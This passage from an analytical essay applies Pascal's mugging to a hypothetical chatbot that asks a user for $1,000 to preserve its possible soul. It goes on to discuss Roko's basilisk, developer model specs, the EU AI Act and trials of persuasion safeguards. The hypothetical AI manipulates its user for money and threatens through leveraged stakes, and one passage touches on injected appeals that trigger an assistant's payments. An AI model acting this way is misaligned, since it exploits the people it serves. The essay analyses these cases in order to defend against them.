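Suppose the user follows Alexander's advice perfectly. She listens to the chatbot, treats its eloquence as no evidence and keeps her credence at one in a million. If the soul is worth $10 billion to her, the chance of saving it is worth $10,000 in expectation. The chatbot is asking for only $1,000, so the argument still favors paying even though her credence hasn't changed.

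Alexander also says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person was right. A credence of zero would stop the wager, but his reasoning about convincing arguments doesn't justify setting it to zero, because a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Refusing to update is still useful because it keeps the chatbot from talking her past a threshold. The chatbot then has to promise more, and she may have a rule that limits what a larger promise can achieve. Refusing also gives her a reason to question the figure of one in a million, because accepting the chatbot's number already lets the argument affect her.

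Fantl's view offers a user more protection if she can claim to know that the chatbot has no soul. He argues that it makes no sense for a factory inspector who fully believes that widget 30 has no defects to think "widget 30 is fine, but I had better check in case it isn't." The inspector can accept that mistakes are possible in general, but that possibility shouldn't affect what he does while he fully believes that this widget is fine. On this view, a user who fully believes that the chatbot has no soul shouldn't pay to protect one.

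However, deep uncertainty makes this knowledge hard to claim. The user may be confident that the probability is low, but if no evidence or agreed method gives even a rough estimate of it, it is unclear what her knowledge would be based on. Her belief also doesn't meet Fantl's condition for amateurs. She rejects the soul because of philosophical intuitions, and the chatbot appeals to intuitions of the same kind, so she can't claim to be a better judge of her own reasons than of the chatbot's.

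Raising the stake may also affect what the user knows. As Salow explains, some philosophers think that whether you know something can depend on what you are deciding, a view Fantl helped develop. On one version, you don't know a claim is true if the small chance that it's false would change which option you prefer. If the soul were worth $1 million to the user, a one-in-a-million chance of saving it would be worth $1, so she would keep her $1,000 and could still know that there is no soul. If it were worth $10 billion, the same chance would be worth $10,000, so she would do better to pay and would no longer know. The chatbot could then destroy her knowledge by naming a larger stake, without giving her any evidence. She can reject this view of knowledge, but she would then have to explain why a chance that would change her decision shouldn't count, which again requires choosing a rule for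 tiny chances.

Fantl's principle is better applied to the claim that she should pay. If she knows that she shouldn't, any argument that she should is misleading, whether or not software can have a soul. This is close to how people treat Pascal's mugging in practice. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he had never heard a coherent argument against it or met anyone who lived by it. Philosophers who accept fanaticism would reply that people's instincts about tiny probabilities are poor evidence. Ballantyne could add that people formed those instincts by dealing with swindlers, and have had very little experience with real chances of one in a million.

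So the strength of her claim to know depends on the case. Someone who refuses a stranger in an alley has plenty of ordinary evidence about strangers who ask for wallets. The chatbot's user has some, since she knows companies profit when people pay to keep a system running. The researcher who wants to dismantle Alex has almost none. Her credence that Alex has a mind is 0.3, so she can't claim to know that destroying it would be harmless.

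## Deciding what to do, and not dismissing real risks

The chatbot's user may end up with a very low credence in its soul, no refutation of its argument, and a rule for tiny chances that she only half believes. She still has to pay or refuse. It helps to have a procedure that doesn't depend on winning the argument:

1. Separate "I cannot answer this" from "I will act on it".
2. Ask who gains if you act.
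3. Refuse deadlines and secrecy.
4. Prefer steps you can undo.
5. Consult people the system did not choose.
6. Ask what would happen if everyone who heard the argument complied.

### What supports the procedure

The expected value of acting on an argument depends on a person's credences and values, and failing to find a flaw should barely change a credence if the persuader is skilled, as Alexander's learned helplessness implies. People who can't fault an argument often feel that honesty obliges them to act on it, but the user can honestly tell the chatbot that she has no answer and is keeping her money. Refusing is also an act and needs as much defence as paying, as a fanatic would point out, so treating refusal as the default is a matter of judgement. The main practical reason to do so is that she can usually pay later but usually can't get her money back.

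Asking who gains from a request helps a user decide how far to discount it as evidence. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Pascal asks why the stranger doesn't buy the pint himself if it matters so much, and the stranger says he left his wallet at home. An operator who profits from payments would send the $1,000 appeal whether or not the chatbot had a soul, so the appeal is almost no evidence that it has one. But people who stand to gain may still be telling the truth, as a drowning man is when he calls for help, so the user then has to look for evidence elsewhere.

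The advice about deadlines and secrecy comes from experience with fraud. Military Consumer, a US government website, explains that scammers hurry people so they won't have time to think or check the story. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tells consumers that honest businesses will give them time to decide. Scammers also use lines such as "Don't trust anyone. They're in on it", listed in The Arab American News, to cut victims off from anyone who might slow them down.

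Decision theory also supports waiting, provided the delay isn't too likely to forfeit the opportunity. Suppose the user can pay $1,000 for what she sees as a one-in-a-million chance of saving a soul worth $2 billion to her. Paying now is worth $1,000 on average after the cost. She could instead spend a week finding out whether her money would make any difference, and she thinks there is an even chance that it wouldn't. If it wouldn't, she keeps her money, for a net gain of zero. If it would, the chance of saving the soul rises to two in a million, and paying is worth $3,000 after the cost. If the opportunity is still there after a week, waiting is therefore worth $1,500 on average, so it is the better choice unless the chance that a week's delay will be too late is more than one in three.

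But if the soul is worth $1 trillion, a chance of about 0.05% that she will be too late is enough to favour paying at once. A persuader who can name any stake can therefore make any delay look reckless. A fanatic can't use the calculation to guard against this, and everyone else has to rely on the record of fraud.

Steps she can undo are valuable because views formed under deep uncertainty often change. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo recalls deciding to follow a newly learned idea in decision theory from then on, and later being glad he had no way to make that decision binding. This is one anecdote, but the point is general. It also applies in the chatbot's favour, since a company can delete a stored model later but can't restore a deleted one. If Pascal was right that acting like a believer produces belief, small monthly payments may be harder to undo than they look.

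Some evidence supports consulting other people. The FINRA Foundation's *Exposed to Scams* compared people who lost money to a scam with people who encountered one and lost nothing. FINRA's *New Fraud Research*, which announced the results, reports that socially isolated people were more likely to lose money. For scams that rely on threats, the FINRA Foundation found that people were also more likely to lose money if they had nobody to discuss the offer with, or if they rated themselves as good at handling money. People who had already heard of the scam were less likely to lose money. These are correlations, and isolated people may differ from others in ways that also make them easier to deceive.

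The advisers should be independent. Suppose a misleading argument convinces 30% of people and a sound one convinces 60%. If the user and two friends judge independently, and she acts only when all three are convinced, a misleading argument succeeds about 3% of the time and a sound one about 22%. The sound argument is twice as likely as the misleading one to convince her alone, but eight times as likely to convince all three. This method fails if the friends share her blind spots or if the chatbot recommended them. It also rejects 78% of sound arguments, so it suits large, irreversible payments better than small favours.

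*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes the method behind the question about everyone complying. You choose the best policy, a rule for responding to whatever you might see, instead of choosing the best act after seeing what has happened. If a million users receive the chatbot's appeal and all of them pay, the operator collects $1 billion. That money would attract imitators, who would build systems to make the same appeal whether or not it was true. The size of the sum is not itself the problem, because a million payments might also do a million times as much good. A sincere charity does better on this test, since a vaccination campaign that everyone gave to would run out of people to vaccinate.

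People disagree about how much this should matter to one user, whose refusal hardly affects the operator's income. But an operator who tests different wordings counts every response, so her answer has some influence on which appeals other people receive.

### Threats and Roko's basilisk

So far the chatbot has only pleaded, but it could threaten instead, as the mugger did in Yudkowsky's 2007 thought experiment. Threats need separate treatment because the threatener creates the danger to get paid, and would have less reason to do so if nobody ever paid.

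Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay, so someone who would refuse never gets a blackmail letter. Someone who receives the letter and compares losing $1,000 with losing $1 million will pay, and the blackmailer sends it because she can predict this.

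Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that you should refuse to pay even after receiving the letter. On their theory, you choose as if your choice determined what your decision procedure recommends everywhere it is used, including in the blackmailer's prediction. Refusing can be right even if she sometimes predicts wrongly. If she has a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting that a refuser will pay, refusing costs $900 on average, while being someone who pays costs $1,000. If her error rate is above 0.1%, paying is cheaper.

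Roko's basilisk is this kind of blackmail by a machine that doesn't exist yet. In July 2010 a user called Roko suggested on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, that an otherwise benevolent future AI might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more, which would make the AI more likely to exist. The argument is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it would supposedly put you in danger. According to LessWrong's *Roko’s basilisk*, Roko intended the argument as a reason not to build such an AI.

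Most people on the forum rejected the argument. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, so punishing them would use resources without changing what they did. Roko's answer depends on the AI having committed itself to punishing people, and on people acting now on what they can work out about it. LessWrong illustrates this with Alice, who can read the source code of Bob, a program that will exist after her. If the code makes Bob do things she would hate unless she leaves him money, she has a reason to leave some. But nobody can read the code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. The AI would also do better if people believed in the punishment and it then did not carry it out.

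A policy of ignoring such threats removes much of the remaining motive for them, because the AI benefits from binding itself to punish people only if some who hear the argument help as a result. Yudkowsky recommended this policy in 2010, along with still accepting bargains that benefit both sides.

*Roko’s basilisk may work on humans* objects that the usual reasons for dismissing the argument are inconclusive. That is true, since a future AI might punish people out of spite or by mistake. But such an AI could just as easily punish the people who had helped it, so fear of punishment is a poor reason to help.

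Suppressing a frightening argument can also backfire. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, partly to spare people nightmares. The ban drew attention to the argument and made outsiders think the forum believed it. A user frightened by such an argument is probably better off discussing it with someone calm.

### When a policy of not paying fails

The case for refusing in the blackmail example weakens as the threatened harm grows, which matters for muggings. If refusers receive the threat by mistake with probability e, and it would do harm H, refusing costs e × H on average. Refusing is better only if that is less than the payment demanded. If the harm is $1 million and the payment is $1,000, e must be below 0.1%. If the harm is $1 trillion, e must be below one in a billion. A mugger who threatens 3^^^^3 people can exceed any such limit, so the victim still has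 to judge how likely it is that the mugger can carry out the threat, and still needs a rule for tiny probabilities.

Some philosophers also doubt that refusing makes sense once the threat has arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and your choice will never affect any future threat. "Of course you should pay!" he writes, because not being blackmailed is no longer an option. He agrees that people known to refuse do better in one sense, since they face fewer threats. But someone so proud that she would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit can get the same benefit without a new decision theory. Both sides can therefore recommend becoming known as a refuser before any threat arrives, and the $1,000 user can do that without settling who is right.

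Kidnappings provide evidence from outside philosophy. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jenkins (2018) warns that kidnappers may not know that the United States refuses concessions, may not believe it, or may benefit from taking hostages anyway, for example through publicity or concessions from another government. RAND's research in the early 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. The United States broke its own rule by secretly selling arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers reduces kidnapping more than any policy on ransoms.

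Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimate in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. The two findings are compatible if kidnappers respond to whether governments pay rather than to what governments announce.

A law can make refusal more believable. *Ransomware in 2026* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that North Carolina and Florida prohibit public bodies from paying ransoms to hackers who lock their computers. An official quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states’ efforts to ban gov’t ransomware payments* said that North Carolina's law discourages attackers and takes the decision away from victims. This explains the reasoning behind the law but doesn't show that attacks have fallen.

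A private user has no such law, and an operator who sends the same message to a million people won't check her policy first. Her refusal still denies the operator one payment, but she shouldn't expect it to prevent the threat.

She could also mistake a request for a threat. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but go to war because they disagree about what counts as bullying. A chatbot that says "the company will switch me off" may only be warning her. It is threatening her if it controls the harm and will cause it unless she pays. The case is harder if the company would delete the model unless she paid, because the company may be trying to frighten her or may be unable to afford the computers.

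Even a real threat can be too weak to matter. Instructions for AI agents in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) include the example of a deluded person who threatens to kill an immortal being unless it pays $100. The chatbot's appeal has a similar flaw if the danger is a shutdown and its soul is immortal.

### Small risks that deserve attention

Someone who gets used to refusing these arguments may start to dismiss real dangers. Gregory Lewis, who works on risks to humanity's survival, argues that people routinely and sensibly guard against risks of around one in a million. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance of a fatal crash from engine failure at well under one in a million per flight. Even so, airliners are designed to be able to land with one engine out, and pilots train for engine failures and plan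 for one before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the planning would almost certainly be fine, but people don't regard pilots who do it as victims of Pascal's mugging.

Lewis suggests that a risk of one in a million or more is too large to dismiss as a mugging. He leaves open whether a risk of one in 10⁶⁰ is different. A precaution against a one-in-a-million risk may still not be worth taking, but ordinary expected value reasoning can show that.

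His road-crossing estimate shows how easily a probability threshold can mislead. He starts with about 2,000 injuries a year among 70 million people in the UK, each crossing a road once a day, which is about 0.08 injuries per million crossings. If failing to look both ways makes an injury 100 times more likely, each careless crossing has a risk of about 8 in a million. Someone who treats chances below one in 100,000 as zero would see no reason to look. But if she never looked during 60 years of daily crossings, her chance of at least one injury would be about 16%.

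Anyone can divide a risk into smaller parts, such as single journeys or single inspections, until each part looks small enough to ignore. To prevent this, Lewis proposes taking a risk seriously if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it.

The chatbot's figure of one in a million is exactly at that threshold, so the user can't dismiss it for being too small. She can still object that the chatbot made the figure up, whereas airlines count engine failures. Lewis would rather lower a poorly supported estimate than rule the claim out, which leaves her with a smaller number that she still can't measure.

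The chatbot might also argue that small chances add up across the million users it talks to. The risks of crossing a road add up because an accident on Monday hardly affects whether there is one on Tuesday. But whether software can have an immortal soul is a single question, and if the answer is no, all million payments are wasted. Making a million payments therefore puts more money at risk, while the chance that any of them does good stays at about one in a million.

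### The chance that your action matters

People often defend work on dangers from AI by saying that the chance of catastrophe is high, so the work can't be a Pascal's mugging. Thornley (2026) thinks the relevant probability is instead the chance that your action changes the outcome. In Thornley's example, God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to make it land on heaven in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging because the chance that handing over your wallet affects the coin is minute.

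Thornley doesn't conclude that work on AI safety is a mugging. Thornley thinks one person's chance of making a difference is far from negligible, because the field is still changing quickly and most people are only a few acquaintances away from a political leader or the head of an AI company. The size of that chance is still a matter of judgement. Governments have a much better chance of changing the outcome than most individuals do, so a low estimate for one person doesn't show that governments should ignore the problem.

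The mugging in Balfour's dialogue shows why the distinction is useful. The stranger cites published estimates that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about ten quadrillion future lives. He then claims that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that would end humanity. He says the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, but it is £2 short on an electricity bill and needs to sell one more pint to finish the vaccine in time. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the pint would make the difference. The pint therefore has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion lives, which is ten lives on average.

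Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early for some other reason. That cuts the expected gain to a tenth of a life, which is still well worth £2, so he buys the pint. The stranger then tells him that he will have to base his choices on the future of humanity for the rest of his life. Driving to one shop might take him past a diplomatic building, where he could crash into an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Each of his actions has some such chance of ending the world, and even a tiny difference in that chance between two actions would outweigh everything else he cares about.

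The large future population and the high risk of extinction are both plausible, but Pascal can't tell from either whether the pint matters. If a vaccine that could save humanity depended on £2, the brewery's own staff would probably find the money, and Pascal could telephone them. These points don't reduce the chance that the pint matters to zero, so a committed fanatic still has to compare it with the chances attached to everything else he could do with £2.

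### Sincere appeals for AI welfare

Some people who ask for better treatment of AI systems are sincere, and some may be right. Whether AI systems have minds is still a separate question from whether a particular action would help them. Even if AI systems very probably have minds, a particular donation may not help any of them. But their welfare doesn't become a Pascalian concern just because one person's complaint is unlikely to change a company's behaviour.

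Agar's researcher has a 0.3 credence that Alex has a mind, and dismantling Alex would certainly end whatever life Alex has. Neither the probability nor the potential harm is tiny, so she should weigh this risk as she would any other serious one. She could store the parts and decide later.

In an intermediate case, a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a chatbot can suffer and, if it can, a 1% chance that her complaint would lead its maker to stop a practice that causes it suffering. Her complaint then has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping, which is a hundred times the chance in the $1,000 appeal, and takes ten minutes to write. These figures are invented, but people can investigate how companies respond to complaints, and the argument doesn't depend on an infinite stake or an immortal soul.

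Companies face the slicing problem in a stronger form. A developer could treat the possible suffering in each conversation as negligible and never consider the millions of conversations together. But its policy covers all of them and directly determines how people may use the system. If there is a 1% chance that the system suffers under that policy, there is roughly a 1% chance that changing the policy would prevent suffering, so the developer can't dismiss the risk by saying that its own influence is small.

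Asking who gains from a claim can also be unfair to an AI system that really has interests, because it would benefit from telling the truth. A user who ignored every request that would benefit the AI making it would ignore that system too. She can reduce this danger by requiring little evidence before taking small steps, such as passing a claim on to independent researchers, and much more before sending a large sum.

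### What to do about the $1,000

The user should keep her money. She can tell the chatbot that its argument is interesting, end the conversation and talk the argument over with a friend before the chatbot has another chance to persuade her. She should ask the company about the money and the stored copy, using contact details she looks up herself. If the appeal turns out to be a sales technique, she can report it. If she cares about the welfare of AI systems, she can set aside money for that cause and choose the recipient herself.

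A larger stake, a more moving appeal or a new deadline shouldn't change her answer. Evidence that her payment would make a difference could help change it, but wouldn't be enough on its own. If the company proved this, her chance of saving the soul might rise from one in 100 million to one in a million, but that is only the chatbot's original figure, and she would have no better reason to believe in the soul.

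Evidence about the chatbot's mind would matter more if it came from people who don't profit from the payments, and if it would be hard to explain if the system felt nothing. Such evidence would support the claim that the chatbot can suffer, but would have little bearing on immortality. Suppose it raised her credence in suffering to 10%, and she learned that her $1,000 had a 50% chance of preventing that suffering. Her payment would then have a 5% chance of helping, and would be worth making if she valued preventing the suffering at more than $20,000 and nothing cheaper would do the same.

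## Safeguards in AI systems and institutions, and how to test them

Advice to keep the money, end the conversation and phone a friend helps only people who remember it in time. An operator who sends the $1,000 appeal to a million users can succeed even if only a few forget the advice. Developers and lawmakers can protect those few too, by limiting what a chatbot may do or by making it easier to reverse actions it has persuaded people to take.

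### What developers ask of their models

The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, includes a short list of red lines for all uses of the models, among them a promise not to allow their use for "manipulation" or "for undermining human autonomy". In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged.

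The new version has more on how to advise people. OpenAI thinks a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model should instead raise consequences the person has overlooked, help them reflect, and leave the decision to them.

These rules probably exclude the crude form of the $1,000 appeal, in which a chatbot presses its user for money to keep itself running. The sincere form is harder to exclude. If a user asks what people owe to AI systems and the model cites a small chance that something enormous is at stake, it has not lied or applied pressure. It has also raised a consequence the user may have overlooked, which OpenAI wants its models to do.

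The most useful wording for her may be a default about objectivity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the model should approach questions objectively and not take a side merely because it thinks the user would like that. An objective answer to her question would mention that the soul might be better off if the machine stopped, and that nobody has any basis for the figure of one in a million. But users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, so a company can have its fundraising chatbot argue only one side. The user then has to rely on the red line, which protects her only if a one-sided argument made of true statements counts as manipulation.

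In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* warned against steering users with an agenda and also committed to letting people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. These two aims can conflict. A sincere wager is a difficult case for the model, and Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the 2026 version of the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

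Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* serves the same purpose for the company's Claude models. It requires them to be honest in several respects, including being truthful, calibrated, non-deceptive and non-manipulative (Mowshowitz, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and good arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats Claude's reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a warning sign.

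A sincere wager could meet all of those conditions, because its method is visible. Requiring the model to be calibrated, meaning no more confident than the evidence allows, offers more protection. It rules out a claim such as "at least one in a million" about the model's own soul, because nobody knows that lower limit. But a calibrated model could still produce the argument that the probability is unknown and the stakes might be huge, and some users would pay in response.

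Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers what a model can do, regardless of its instructions. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm on a large scale. DeepMind then reviews whether its precautions are adequate before releasing the model. Because the threshold depends on effects, a model could reach it even if its statements were true and polite. But a case involving one user's $1,000 is far too small to reach the threshold, and the framework governs decisions about releasing a model, so it wouldn't stop any particular reply.

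Both OpenAI and Anthropic protect their models against wagers more firmly than they protect users. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gives no default authority to instructions inside a quoted message or a web page. It also tells its models not to let such material change how they interpret higher-ranking rules, even when the material contains a moral argument, such as a claim that many people will die unless the model complies. Anthropic wants Claude to keep to a few absolute prohibitions even when it meets a compelling argument for breaking one, though Claude may admit that the argument is interesting. The user can get some of this protection too. If an AI assistant handles her email and bank account, the chatbot's appeal should reach the assistant only as text to report to her, and should not be able to trigger a payment.

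These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models don't always follow them. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, for example, the ordinary version of GPT-4o almost always tried to promote a conspiracy theory when instructed to. A written rule against a behaviour is weak evidence that a model avoids it, and a reason to test whether it does.

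### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans certain uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not this ban.

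To show that a system breaks the rule on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
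4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator could establish the third point by comparing users who received the $1,000 appeal with similar users who did not. The fourth depends on the user's circumstances, since some people can easily spare $1,000 and others need it for rent. Nobody has to prove that the operator intended harm.

An openly stated wager may escape on the first two points. The chatbot states its price, admits that it probably has no soul, and shows its multiplication. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. An operator could argue that the appeal gave the user everything she needed for an informed decision, and that the regulator merely dislikes the decision she made.

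The regulator would have a better case if the operator had hidden something, such as a saved copy of the model that makes the payment pointless, or months of testing to find the wording that brings in the most money. It could also challenge the "one in a million" figure. Nobody can prove that the chatbot has no soul, but the operator's records might prove that a copywriter chose the figure without using any method to estimate it. Presenting an invented figure as an estimate is arguably deceptive, though the regulator would still have to show that the figure impaired the user's decision.

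A separate part of Article 5 forbids systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, when this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it could apply to an honest wager that an operator aimed at people with dementia. The listed vulnerabilities don't include loneliness or a habit of taking philosophical arguments seriously.

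### Trials of warnings, inoculation and AI critics

The simplest defence is to label AI-written messages. Hölbling and colleagues describe a theory that people may resist or reinterpret a message when they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. If the theory is right, labels ought to help.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message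 was, or whether they meant to share it.

Warnings about personalised messages have also worked poorly. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Fabio Carrella and colleagues (2025) showed people political adverts that did or didn't match their personality, and warned some of them about the targeting. The matched adverts were still more persuasive when people had been warned. Both kinds of warning identify the source or the method, but the reader still has to work out what is wrong with the argument. A label would add even less in the $1,000 case, where the user already knows that she is talking to a machine.

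Inoculation means showing people a weakened form of a trick in advance, so that they recognise it later. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six controlled studies with 6,464 participants, the videos helped people recognise the techniques. The team then ran two of the videos as adverts on YouTube and asked some viewers a test question within about a day. Among 22,632 people, those who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to name the technique correctly.

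Learning to recognise a trick is useful only if people don't start seeing it where it isn't. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five earlier studies of two inoculation games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, to separate players' ability to distinguish true news from fake and their general readiness to call news fake. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games made players more inclined to call everything fake without improving their ability to tell the two apart.

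A later analysis by Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025) was more favourable. It pooled 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that people became better at distinguishing reliable from unreliable news without becoming more suspicious overall. Two of the researchers helped to develop this kind of inoculation, but their analysis is much larger than the earlier one, and inoculation probably does help somewhat with news. Its effect on wagers is unknown, but the FINRA Foundation found that people who had heard of a scam were less likely to fall for it, which gives some reason for hope.

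A more ambitious defence is to have a second AI criticise the first. Early trials in which people wrote the arguments, such as Alicia Parrish and colleagues' *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), found no benefit. Longer debates worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a story they couldn't read in full. Judges who heard two human experts argue for opposite answers were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

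An AI can also correct people's beliefs after they have been misled. Costello and colleagues found that when a first conversation with an AI had led people to believe conspiracy theories, a second, corrective conversation reversed that effect.

These successes depend on questions that have answers. A debater can quote the line of the story that exposes a false claim, and a corrective chatbot can give the facts about chemtrails. An AI critic has no comparable evidence about souls, but it could still point out the missing column in the user's decision table, the invented probability and the unasked question about the saved copy. If it were told to attack whatever the first system argued, it would attack good arguments too, and the user would hear an objection to everything.

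### Telling discernment from stubbornness

A safeguard can work by making people reject everything, so a test has to include sound arguments as well as unsound ones. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, untrained people accept 40% of unsound arguments and 70% of sound ones, and that after a training course these rates fall to 20% and 35%. A researcher who tested only unsound arguments would conclude that the course had halved the danger. But acceptance of sound arguments has also halved, so the course has made people more likely to reject any argument without making them better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

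| | Unsound arguments accepted | Sound arguments accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 70% | 1.75 |
| After the course | 20% | 35% | 1.75 |
| After a better course | 20% | 65% | 3.25 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio for an acceptance, and the first course leaves it unchanged. Participants could have achieved the same figures without the course by tossing a coin whenever an argument convinced them and rejecting it on tails.

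Their rejections have become less informative to anyone relying on them to screen arguments. Before the course, they rejected 60% of unsound arguments and 30% of sound ones, so they were twice as likely to reject an unsound argument as a sound one. Afterwards they rejected 80% of unsound arguments and 65% of sound ones, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to reject an unsound one.

Stubbornness can still be worth having if most of the arguments people meet are bad. If 90 out of 100 arguments were unsound, the untrained group would make 39 mistakes, accepting 36 unsound arguments and rejecting three sound ones, while the trained group would make 24 or 25. If only half were unsound, the trained group would do worse, with 42 or 43 mistakes instead of 35. A company that wants to protect its users this way should tell them that it is teaching them to reject arguments.

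A trial of a safeguard can easily be large enough to detect its benefit but too small to detect its harm. If each person judges one argument, about 80 people per group give the conventional 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of people misled. Detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in the share who choose the better course after a sound argument takes about 1,400 per group. A small trial that finds "no significant effect on sound arguments" may therefore have missed a real loss.

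Researchers also need to measure what people do. Hölbling and colleagues note that ratings of how effective a message seems may overestimate its effect in real life. Belief ratings are also too coarse for studying wagers, so a trial could give participants a bonus and let the chatbot ask for some of it.

A realistic trial would also give the persuading system the course materials and let it refine its appeals on trained volunteers, because an operator will keep rewriting an appeal until it works despite whatever training the public has had. Researchers would then recalculate the ratio with new trained volunteers.

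### Who decides which arguments are sound

A trial about whether souls exist has no answer key, as a trial about geography would, so someone has to judge which arguments are sound. Most of those who could do so have a stake in the result. A developer that wants to delete old models without objections could label every argument for machine souls unsound, while an operator that sells companionship might prefer to label them sound.

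OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for reluctance. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Grading arguments about souls for hundreds of millions of people would put OpenAI in a similar position on religion.

Much of the testing can avoid the question of whether souls exist. Researchers can write pairs of appeals that are identical except for one detail that matters whatever the answer. For example, the company could confirm in one version that it will delete the model unless somebody pays, and in the other that it will keep a copy whatever happens. The second appeal gives participants less reason to pay, whatever they believe about souls. A good safeguard should make people refuse the second appeal more often without having the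 same effect on the first. Other pairs could differ in whether the appeal gives a source for its probability or mentions a cheaper way of getting the same result.

Another option is to reverse the argument, and Israelsen and colleagues show how to score this. For each religion, they averaged how strongly a model encouraged joining it and how strongly it encouraged leaving it, both on a seven-point scale. The model's asymmetry is the absolute difference between those two scores, averaged across religions. They also measured how far the model's replies were from neutral overall. They regard a model as coherent if it questions every conversion or if it affirms every conversion, so they didn't have to decide which religion is true.

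A tester could do the same with requests to keep a system running for the sake of its soul and requests to switch it off for the same reason. Both scores are necessary, because a chatbot that promoted both wagers equally strongly would have an asymmetry of zero. A nonzero asymmetry doesn't prove bias, since there may be good reasons to favour one side.

Scoring the replies with an AI can give different results from scoring them with human raters. Israelsen and colleagues used GPT-5.4, whose scores mostly matched those of human raters but differed for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often suggested combining the old faith with the new one. The human raters tended to score this as strong encouragement because the user gained beliefs, while GPT-5.4 tended to score it as discouragement because the user kept the old ones.

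Pairing and reversal will not classify every argument. A panel that included religious believers, philosophers who take machine minds seriously and others who don't could at least identify the arguments on which its members disagree. Researchers could then leave those arguments out of the ratio and use a more modest test for them, such as whether the safeguard helps people name the assumption each argument depends on.

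### Safeguards that don't judge the argument

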